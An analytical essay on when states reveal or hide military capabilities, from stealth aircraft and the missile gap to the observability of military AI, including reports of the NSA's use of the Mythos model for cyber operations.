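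The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, was a classified programme, but the United States disclosed that it was developing stealth technology eight years before it acknowledged the aircraft. *Aviation Week* reported on the early research in June 1975. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced the work, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1. The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in October 1983. In 1986 Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, chose not to use it in a raid on Libya because that would have revealed it. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the aircraft until 10 November 1988, five years after it entered service.

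The Air Force also developed the larger B-2 bomber in secret, ranking security above the aircraft's performance, schedule and cost. Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15% to the price. Even so, the FBI discovered in 1981 that an engineer had sold the Soviets information about the bomber's radar. Congress suspected the Pentagon of using secrecy to avoid scrutiny, and in June 1986 the Air Force published the programme's total cost. It later showed the aircraft to the public, twelve days after unveiling the F-117.

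Mahnken offers five criteria for deciding what to reveal:

- how much the rival thinks the capability changes the military balance
- how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react
- how quickly the rival could counter it
- how much effort that would take
- how quickly the owner could take the next step in the competition.

By these criteria, stealth was a good candidate for disclosure. The Soviets gave very high priority to defending their airspace, their defences depended on radar, and replacing those defences would be slow and expensive. The United States was also already developing a second stealth aircraft. Mahnken reports that Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8% a year after the F-117 was deployed. But the Pentagon didn't acknowledge the aircraft until five years after its deployment, so the rise doesn't show that the official unveiling worked. Brown's announcement, press reports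 and espionage could all have contributed.

The history of stealth also suggests that disclosures are less strategic than the theory implies. Brown spoke during an election campaign, the Reagan administration waited until just after the 1988 election to make its disclosure, and Congress pushed for the B-2's cost to be made public. A rival that reads every disclosure as a message meant for it will sometimes be wrong.

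Mahnken is even willing to hint at capabilities that may not exist. One precedent is the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of American missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984. Officials planned to blow up the target if an interceptor came near it, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, officials abandoned the planned explosion but illuminated the target to make it easier to find, then announced a success. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because belief in American technical superiority would have suffered if the Soviets had discovered a bluff.

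Such bluffs may make a rival waste money, but they work by convincing it of a gap that doesn't exist, which is dangerous. Mahnken himself warns that China is a much stronger economic competitor than the Soviet Union was, so provoking it into spending more is unlikely to benefit the United States unless the United States spends much less than China does.

### Revealing in a crisis

Mahnken shares Long's doubts about revealing capabilities during a crisis. Jensen et al. (2024) are more hopeful in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They use a formal model in which an aggressor and a defender are each unsure of the other's strength, and identify three situations in which revealing a capability makes sense.

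A state that is much stronger than its rival realises can "reveal to substitute", which means showing a new weapon instead of making a more dangerous military move. For this to work, the advantage must be real and large, and the rival's intelligence services must notice the display and interpret it correctly. If China were blockading Taiwan, for instance, the United States could use such a display only if it was confident that it had the advantage, alone or with allies.

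If the two sides are about equal and one is taking reckless risks, the other can "reveal to reduce risk" by showing a secret capability. This reminds the risk-taker how damaging a war might be and gives the two sides time to negotiate. It requires detailed knowledge of the rival's leaders, because they may be gambling more for domestic political reasons than because of a military estimate. This also weakens the argument, since leaders who are gambling to save their own position may not care much about a change in the military odds.

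A state can also "reveal to compensate" when a poor performance in one war has lowered its rivals' opinion of it. Jensen expects Russia to show off more new capabilities than the United States in the coming years because of its poor performance in Ukraine. But rivals can recognize this motive and may discount the display as a bluff.

The CSIS report describes its model only in words, without equations, so readers cannot check how much the results depend on particular assumptions. Its disagreement with Long is largely about the value of time. A display that ends a blockade and leads to a lasting settlement is worth giving up the secret, but if the rival withdraws, fixes its weaknesses and returns, the revealing state will face the next crisis without its advantage.

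### An experiment with a secret exploit

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how a secret capability affects the side that has it, whereas the theories so far concern the side that lacks it. Its war game had 580 players, many of them military officers, officials and academics, in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

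The researchers randomly gave some teams a secret cyber exploit for attacking the network that the neighbour's leaders used to control their nuclear weapons. The briefing gave the exploit a high probability of blocking a nuclear launch, but did not say how long it would remain available. Some teams instead learned that the neighbour had a similar exploit against them, and others had both the exploit and the vulnerability, or neither.

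| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit they were given, second scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyber attack on its nuclear command. Nineteen plans combined the cyber attack with other kinds of attack. The exploit seems to have made a wider attack look feasible.

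Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. Trusting the exploit was not necessarily overconfident, since players had been briefed that it would probably work. Better evidence is that just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario anyway. Teams also tended to play down their own vulnerability, even though the briefing described it in nearly the same words as the exploit.

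The teams that knew they were vulnerable give a rough idea of what might happen if a state revealed such an exploit. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and none of the teams with only the vulnerability launched any. But some vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate the decision. One ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked the command network. Disclosure could therefore deter a deliberate nuclear strike but also make an accidental one more likely.

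These results warrant some caution because the game had no live opponent and, if the four groups were about the same size, 21% represents only about six teams. The researchers also made the exploit unusually powerful, and they acknowledge that one this effective is unlikely unless a state's network is highly centralised and has few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* also argues that a network's structure determines what a cyber attack can achieve, and that highly centralised command can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

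### Three AI capabilities

These ideas lead to different conclusions for different kinds of military AI. Suppose a target-recognition model finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images. A rival that knew which features the model relied on could introduce nets, decoys or new paint within weeks, though rebuilding every launcher would take years. If it knew only that its launchers were being found, it would have to guess why. The model's owner could retrain it on pictures of the new camouflage, so some of the damage might be temporary. Copying the software may be fairly easy, but the rival would also need its own large collection of labelled images, showing different equipment. The owner can therefore reveal that it can find launchers without giving up its advantage, provided it hides the sensors, the training data and the cases in which the model fails. If the launchers carry nuclear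 missiles, however, even that limited disclosure could lead the rival to put them on alert or delegate the authority to fire.

Whether to reveal a cyber capability depends largely on whether the secret is one software flaw or a system that keeps finding new ones. A rival can sometimes repair a known flaw in days, so a state with a single valuable exploit has good reason to hide it. A state whose AI finds flaws regularly can reveal one to prove its ability, but the rival then learns that such a system is possible. If the rival can build or buy something similar, it can find and repair the flaws in its own networks first. Even exploits the state never disclosed would then lose value over time, which creates pressure to use them early. The players in the war game also had an exploit that might disappear at any moment.

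A rival cannot counter a planning system, which drafts orders and reassigns units as a battle changes, by repairing a single flaw. The rival could jam or falsify the system's data, but that would require continuing effort. It might obtain a comparable model quickly but still need years to connect it to its own forces and train its staff. A planning system is therefore relatively safe to reveal, and Mahnken similarly suggests disclosing new ways to connect sensors, weapons and vehicles. Montgomery (2019) adds that states have a strong reason to demonstrate a new technology when its military value is uncertain. But a foreign observer who watches a headquarters produce a good plan in ten minutes cannot easily tell whether the software produced it or the staff had rehearsed it beforehand.

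## Why military AI is hard to observe and hard to prove

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked that no departing truck carried the banned SS-20 missile. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, use this arrangement to ask what an AI inspection could look like. The inspectors could do their job by watching the gate because a ballistic missile is too large to carry out unnoticed.

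A trained AI model is a file, and its owner can copy it instantly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require large enrichment plants and materials that instruments can detect. Counting copies of a model would also reveal little, because the number of copies doesn't show how good the model is.

### What a satellite can see

Analysts can count the vehicles that carry the software, but Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. The sensors may be visible from outside, but the algorithm that interprets their data is not. Suppose a satellite photographs forty drone boats in a harbour. The photograph would look the same whether people on shore have to steer the boats or the boats can find targets by themselves. Jamming the radio link could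 stop an attack in the first case but may achieve very little in the second.

Nuclear tests leave physical traces. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Some senior US officials still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over until they saw further evidence. The article predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for detecting superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A modest improvement in targeting software would be no easier to detect.

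Data centres are large, hot and hard to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* says that analysts can estimate their capacity from satellite images and other open sources, but that it is far harder to find out remotely which algorithms they run. Capacity is also an unreliable guide to capability because methods improve. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods were two and a half years ahead of its rival's would need about a tenth of the computing for the same result. The trend may differ for other tasks, but two data centres that look identical could have very different capabilities.

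Analysts could therefore raise false alarms or miss real advances. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead. American agencies could also miss a powerful new model design that needed no unusual amount of hardware, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised US officials in January 2025. The article responds to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a strategy that depends on detecting those bids in time.

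Large data centres matter most during training. Running a trained model generally takes much less computing, so a state could train a model in a well-known commercial data centre and then use it on a vehicle or in an ordinary office. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that some high-risk military uses may not depend on any easily detected facility. This is somewhat less true of newer reasoning models, which perform better with more computing time per answer.

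### One model, many uses

In a collection of essays from RAND, an American research organisation, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military applications are deeply integrated and often functionally identical (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). An analyst who finds a ballistic missile knows roughly what it is for, because it has few civilian uses, but cannot infer an AI system's purpose in the same way. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an air defence network. Even a complete list of a country's data centres would not show how much of their work was military.

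Software also changes faster than ships do. A navy that wants a better destroyer must build or refit one, which usually takes years in a shipyard that satellites can photograph. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* notes that an update can improve a software-based system without visibly changing its physical infrastructure. In August 2026 a Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The Times report, reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), added that developers update many of the most powerful models weekly.

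Military AI capability can also fall without outsiders noticing. Pentagon officials told the Times that they had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven. Whether the replacement models were better or worse, a foreign analyst would still have seen the same forces using a system called Maven.

### Getting value from a model in battle

Changing how an army fights takes longer than a four-day installation. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, argued in an interview for OpenAI that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026, *AI and International Security: Pathways of Impact and Key Uncertainties*). He compared a military that cannot do so to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The Modern War Institute article cites a similar argument by the scholar Jeffrey Ding that a state's ability to absorb technologies such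 as electricity and the internet at scale often matters more than its ability to invent them.

Two armies could buy the same target-recognition model and use it with very different success. One has thousands of recent, labelled pictures of enemy vehicles in mud, snow and camouflage. It has connected its drones directly to its artillery, and its crews have learned when to distrust the software. The other has old pictures, sends targets by telephone, and trained its crews for an afternoon. The first army might hit a moving vehicle that the second would lose, but a list of the model's customers would not show this difference.

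AI planning systems depend on data links and trained staff, as warships do, but they are harder to observe. A rival can watch a fleet exercise from a distance and see how well the ships work together, whereas staff can practise with a planning system indoors on simulated data. To judge how well the staff and system perform, an outsider would need to know about the exercises, failures and repairs, all of which armed forces have good reasons to classify.

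### When the owner is unsure too

A state with a new military AI system may know only how the system performed in tests, whereas Fearon's account of private information assumes that a state knows how strong its secret capabilities make it.

Engineers can measure a missile's range by firing it, and the range will be much the same in wartime. But the accuracy of target-recognition software depends on what it has to recognise, which the enemy can partly control in a war. A high score in tests on last year's vehicles may not predict how well the software recognises vehicles under camouflage nets that the enemy designed after the fighting began.

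Software that advises leaders is harder still to test. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) covers AI for diplomacy, sanctions, crises and the use of force. Opponents in these settings hide their preferences and misrepresent their actions, so testers may have no agreed right answer to compare with the software's advice. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had followed different advice. A strong result may mean little if the test questions were in the model's training data, and it may no longer hold after the next update. Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 research records, mostly titles and abstracts, and found only 12 papers directly about testing AI for this kind of work. Their search could not cover classified tests, but the people who run them face most of the same difficulties.

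Owners can also underestimate their systems. Pruet and colleagues explain that many tasks a model fails at low reasoning effort become possible when it has enough computing power to work through the problem. A model may therefore fail a test only because the testers gave it too little computing power.

Small errors in these estimates matter a great deal for the most dangerous missions. Suppose a state wants to destroy 20 mobile nuclear launchers in a surprise attack, and its software has the same independent chance of finding each one. At 99% per launcher, it has an 82% chance of finding them all. At 95% that drops to 36%, and at 90% to 12%. Peacetime trials may not distinguish between these rates, because the state cannot rehearse against the real launchers while their crews are doing everything they can to hide. Fearon similarly argues in the RAND collection that even a state with very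 advanced AI could not rely on a disarming first strike, because it could not test its systems realistically and would face decoys and other countermeasures.

When a state misjudges its own strength, the bargaining problem differs from the one in Fearon's original theory. In the running example, A expects its secret AI system to raise its chance of winning a prize worth 100 from 50% to 75%, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Now suppose B's forces would adapt so quickly that the system would make no difference. A's true chance is still 50%, as B believes, so B will concede at most 60.

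| A's confidence that the system will work | A's estimate of its chance of winning | Least A accepts | Deals available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 50 | 50 to 60 |
| 80% | 70% | 60 | exactly 60 |
| 100% | 75% | 65 | none |

In the bottom row, A goes to war because it wrongly believes it has an advantage. B's estimate is more accurate, even though B knows nothing about the system. If A shared its test results and B believed them, B would concede up to 85 and the two could settle. But B would concede too much because of A's error, and would have good reason to reopen the deal when the truth came out. Disclosure corrects the rival's mistake when the owner's estimate is right, but here it would spread the owner's mistake to the rival.

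A's doubts make a settlement easier if its leaders take them seriously, but those leaders may get little help in judging how much weight the doubts deserve. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* notes that even experts disagree about what current AI can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers.

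### Why a demonstration may not convince

A state that is confident in its military AI may want a rival to know about it, but public displays are easy to stage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of the Soviet Union, which reportedly made its air force look larger by flying the same planes over a parade more than once. Spectators could at least be sure that those planes existed and could fly. But hidden operators might be steering a supposedly autonomous drone swarm, or the army might have filmed fifty attempts and released the best one.

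B would learn more if it could set the test itself. It could park its own vehicles in a field, disguise them however it liked, and ask A to find them with its software. But B would also learn from the results which disguises worked. A cyber demonstration would likewise risk exposing the flaw it used. A can prove a good deal about a long-range missile while giving away less. Foreign radar operators can track a test flight and confirm the range, but knowing the range does not enable them to shorten it.

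Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this trade-off in their work on why arms control is rare. Access that lets a state check its rival's compliance can also expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later war. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies the argument to AI and notes that the problem is worst where inspectors must enter facilities that mix permitted and prohibited work. Missile silos are less difficult because they are large, fixed, and relatively easy to distinguish from other structures.

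A successful proof also goes out of date quickly. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a state could update its software after inspectors leave, which is far quicker than building another missile. This makes it especially hard for a state to prove that it lacks a capability. Inspectors at a factory gate can report that no banned missiles came out, but a government accused of hiding a model would have to show that no copy existed on any machine it controlled. Researchers are working on ways to check software without exposing its contents, but a government would still have to show that it had presented all the relevant software.

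### Private laboratories

Governments developed the first nuclear weapons and isolated the scientists who built them. By contrast, private companies now develop the most capable AI. They typically publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its abilities and how they tested it. Foreign governments can learn quite a lot about released models from these cards.

The same governments know much less about models that companies keep for internal use. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that a rival's capabilities will be particularly hard to judge when developers hold back their most advanced models for longer. An analyst who relied on published scores would then underestimate the leading laboratories, and might not know by how much.

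When a laboratory supplies AI to a military or intelligence agency, neither has much incentive to discuss it publicly. Pozniak and Sania explain that governments want to hide their tasks, data and standards, while companies face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures. They conclude that the most consequential uses of AI in this field are the least visible.

These arrangements also divide the private information between the company and the agency. The company knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in its own tests, while the agency knows what happened on classified networks. Unless they share what they know, neither can give a full account of the capability, and a spy in one would miss what the other knew. Kreps adds that companies' timelines and incentives can diverge from their governments', which may weaken the signals states try to send. A rival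 could mistake a commercial launch for a government warning, or a real warning for marketing.

### The National Security Agency and Mythos

In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US government networks, began using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not available to the public. Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to let selected organisations use the model to find weaknesses in their software and repair them. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* attributed the restriction to the model's powerful ability to detect and exploit such weaknesses.

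The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, moved in February to cut Anthropic off. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its products for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway.

Later reports described the purpose of Anthropic's Mythos model differently. Business Today's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber model* (2026), drawing on Reuters, described defensive work to find and patch flaws in government systems. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency. The Decoder's summary of that story, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, noted that it was unclear whether the engineers took part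 in active operations.

The New York Times published a fuller account on 16 August. Officials told the paper that the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the US military's defences and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described critical tests of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting down Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

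*Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian cybersecurity site, brought the news to Russian readers within two days. A Russian official could learn from the coverage which model the NSA was testing and that Russian networks were among the targets, but not which networks, whether the NSA had got into any of them, or how much Mythos had added to the skills of the agency's human hackers. The word "experimental" could describe a few cautious trials or a programme already producing intelligence. It was also unclear how widely the agency could use the model, since *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had reported a partial loss of access in June.

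American officials did not fully know what the model could do either, and needed tests to find out. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive Systems 'in Hours'* (2026) reports that the NSA found several vulnerabilities in its own systems while testing Mythos. If that secondhand account is accurate, the agency had overestimated its defences. But it could not infer from a flaw in an American network how well the model would do against a Russian one, where defenders might notice the intrusion and respond.

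Each side could plausibly miscalculate. Russian leaders might assume that the NSA had compromised networks it had never entered, and American leaders might count on access that Russian engineers had already cut off. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also raise the possibility that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, in which case both sides might expect to win.

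### Reasons to expect fewer secrets

The Mythos story can also support a more optimistic view. The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 stealth aircraft five years after it entered service, whereas Axios reported the NSA's use of Mythos twelve days after Project Glasswing began. AI engineers change employers and take their knowledge with them, and many researchers publish their methods. The Modern War Institute article attributes recent advances, including DeepSeek's, largely to developers who released their models openly.

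Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably the best source of evidence. Leading Chinese companies increasingly release them, so American analysts can test a Chinese model on their own images or networks and measure its performance. The US Navy could never test a Soviet submarine this way. Open models also tend to match closed ones fairly soon. Lamberth and Scharre found that open equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months, and in June 2026 Semafor put the best open models less than a year behind the most advanced systems.

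Kreps argues that published evaluations, computing footprints and energy use could let governments track each other's progress without intrusive inspections. The argument assumes moderate openness, and Kreps acknowledges that a state hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy. An open-weight model also shows only the minimum that a rival can do. The Chinese military, for example, may have adapted the public version with secret data, or may have a better model.

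Spies can learn what companies do not publish. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that a few spies in a rival's leading project would provide decent knowledge of its capabilities and plans. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage writes that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their technology. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

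But the benefits of spying may be very uneven. AI Frontiers describes security at Western laboratories as shockingly lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that is far freer to monitor people at home. So Beijing may have a good picture of American models while Washington has to guess about unreleased Chinese ones. Beijing's knowledge could still help prevent a war over a hidden American advantage, because China would know to concede more, but it would not correct an American mistake about China.

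All these channels reveal more about models than about the forces that use them. If Chinese spies stole the complete weights of an American targeting model, they could measure its accuracy on their own images and look for ways to fool it. But they would not know whether American gun crews trusted its suggestions, or how long a target's location took to get from the drone to the gun. To find that out, they would need sources in the units.

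## Capability gaps that did not exist, and estimates of the AI gap today

In February 1960, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers by mid-1961, but it had only four by then. The CIA has since released the forecasts, much of the reasoning behind them and its own review of what went wrong, so historians can trace the mistake almost month by month. Nobody can yet do this for American and Chinese estimates of each other's military AI, but the missile case suggests what to look for.

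### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The bomber gap came first, after Soviet commanders made their fleet of long-range jet bombers look larger than it was at a 1955 air display. Many American officials concluded that Moscow was pulling ahead, and the US Air Force expanded its own bomber fleet to a peak of more than 2,500. By 1960, U-2 photographs had shown that the Soviet lead was imaginary, but the small number of Soviet bombers then contributed to the mistaken belief in a missile gap. According to the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970), which contains the agency's 1968 review of its error, analysts presumed that Moscow had cut back on bombers to build missiles.

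Events in 1957 seemed to confirm this. On 26 August Moscow announced a successful ICBM test, and on 4 October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December US agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In a Senate speech on 14 August 1958, John F. Kennedy warned that the most critical years of the "gap" would be 1960 to 1964 (Kennedy, 1958).

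The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by announcing on 5 February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A paper by CIA officials that June accepted the claim as fact, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents. But the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that Moscow deployed it at only one operational site. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to field a few of these missiles and wait for a better design.

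The estimate of February 1960 compares with the real numbers as follows.

| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast of the intelligence agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Satellites settled the question. The U-2 could photograph only strips of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. As later satellites covered more ground, suspected launch sites turned out to be something else or barely under construction. The September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, which was still too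 high.

By then, fear of a missile gap had already changed American forces. After Sputnik the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and by 1961, perhaps as early as 1959, it was ahead in ICBMs. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and his colleagues concluded in February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. Kennedy still asked Congress on 28 March for money to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. Some of that spending had a separate justification, because American bombers and early missiles sat on poorly protected bases. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap nevertheless helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted beyond the Cold War.

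In the bargaining example, suppose B wrongly believes that A has a secret system and a 75% chance of winning, when the true figure is 50%. B will concede up to 85 and A will accept as little as 40, so the error does not itself cause a war. But B may also arm until it thinks the two sides are level. Since they were level to begin with, B ends up well ahead, and A, which knew its own strength all along, faces a real gap. The Soviet Union was in roughly A's position by 1962, except that it had been behind from the start.

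### Why the correction took four years

American radars and listening posts could follow Soviet missile tests, but they revealed almost nothing about factories or launch sites away from the test ranges. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers. He gave them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer, and defence planners needed figures.

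Those figures were hard to lower because nobody could prove that the missing missiles did not exist. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the known test range, and rated none as probable and four as possible. Roland Inlow, the CIA's chief missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any trace of them. The Air Force replied that the search had missed them, and nobody could refute this because so much of the Soviet Union had not been photographed. The CIA's estimators were also unwilling to treat a lack of evidence for deployment as evidence that no missiles had been deployed.

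The estimators did respond to some evidence. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met in August, it counted only 15 and concluded that Moscow was not running a crash programme after all. But it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

The armed services also had money at stake. In their 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, expected about 50. The CIA's figure was in between. Budgets can explain why the services disagreed, but not why everyone's estimate was too high, since even 50 was more than twelve times the actual number. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, forecast ICBM numbers more accurately but then did rather badly on shorter-range Soviet missiles. The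 difference seems to come from the assumptions each group brought to the evidence.

American openness made the United States look weaker by comparison. Newspapers covered US launch failures while Soviet failures stayed secret, and critics compared the missiles Washington had announced with those Moscow might be able to build. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to get a more reassuring estimate, and they questioned the CIA's director about it for most of a day.

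Good evidence also took time to affect the estimates. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that very few ICBMs were operational. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the estimate issued in June stayed cautious because officials were not yet sure of him and his material sharply contradicted their expectations. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates definitive proof to a satellite mission late in 1961. Gilpatric may therefore have remembered the discovery as quicker and more clear-cut than it was, since he could not have proved his conclusion in March 1961, though it was right.

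### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, so the White House was embarrassed when his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, informally told reporters in early 1961 that he had found no such gap. In later guidance, Murrow, the broadcaster who had become head of the US Information Agency, called the gap "a matter of limited significance" and pointed out that the United States had more bombers.

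In the autumn, during a crisis over Western access to Berlin, the administration became much blunter. In *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, Gilpatric (1961) told business leaders in Virginia on 21 October that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. He listed hundreds of long-range bombers, dozens of ICBMs and 96 missiles on Polaris submarines. He also hinted that Washington could see through Soviet secrecy, but did not mention its satellites. Time's *Our Real Strength*, which printed extracts, noted that the president and the State Department had approved the text. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric connected the speech with Berlin and with discussions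 among the NATO allies.

Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had. The speech made it clear to him and everyone else that Washington knew too, so he could no longer bluff about their number. In the spring of 1962 he decided to send medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States. The Soviet plan called for 40 launchers there. The Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers at home in mid-1962, so the plan would have roughly doubled the number of its land-based launchers able to hit American territory.

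The timing and the numbers fit the argument that Gilpatric helped provoke the deployment. Khrushchev's memoirs partly support it, since he wrote that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power. But he also gave the defence of Cuba as a purpose, and the United States had sponsored an invasion of the island in April 1961. American missiles in Turkey, close to Soviet territory, were a further grievance. Officials in Washington also saw several motives. A memorandum of 17 October 1962 by the CIA's director, John McCone, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*, listed both giving Cuba a means of retaliation and adding to Soviet striking power. Gilpatric told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had regarded the missiles as an important tactical step, not a major strategic one.

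The real imbalance would have troubled Khrushchev even if Gilpatric had said nothing, because American missiles were entering service in growing numbers. The speech probably made the problem more urgent by ending his bluff. It is harder to show that the speech achieved its purpose in Berlin. On 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, Khrushchev had already dropped his deadline for a German peace treaty, and six days after the speech American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a Berlin checkpoint.

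### What Washington says about Chinese military AI

American officials now publish much more about a rival's AI than they did about Soviet missiles, but in less precise terms. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) to the Senate. Gabbard (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. She gave no figure for the American lead and did not separate a lead in commercial models from a lead in military use.

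The assessment gives AI more weight than earlier editions did. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes its statement that China is driving AI adoption at scale with its large pool of talent, extensive data and government funding. It also describes the use of AI for targeting in recent conflicts as a significant shift in warfare. These statements show that US agencies are worried, but a reader could not work out from them how a Chinese AI-equipped force would perform against an American one.

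The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) gives a mixed picture of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It reports that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap in language models during 2024, and that the PLA has formal channels for bringing civilian advances into military systems, including joint conferences, research funds and state laboratories. AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises. But the PLA was still working out the theory and doctrine for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, and China remained behind the West in the most advanced AI chips.

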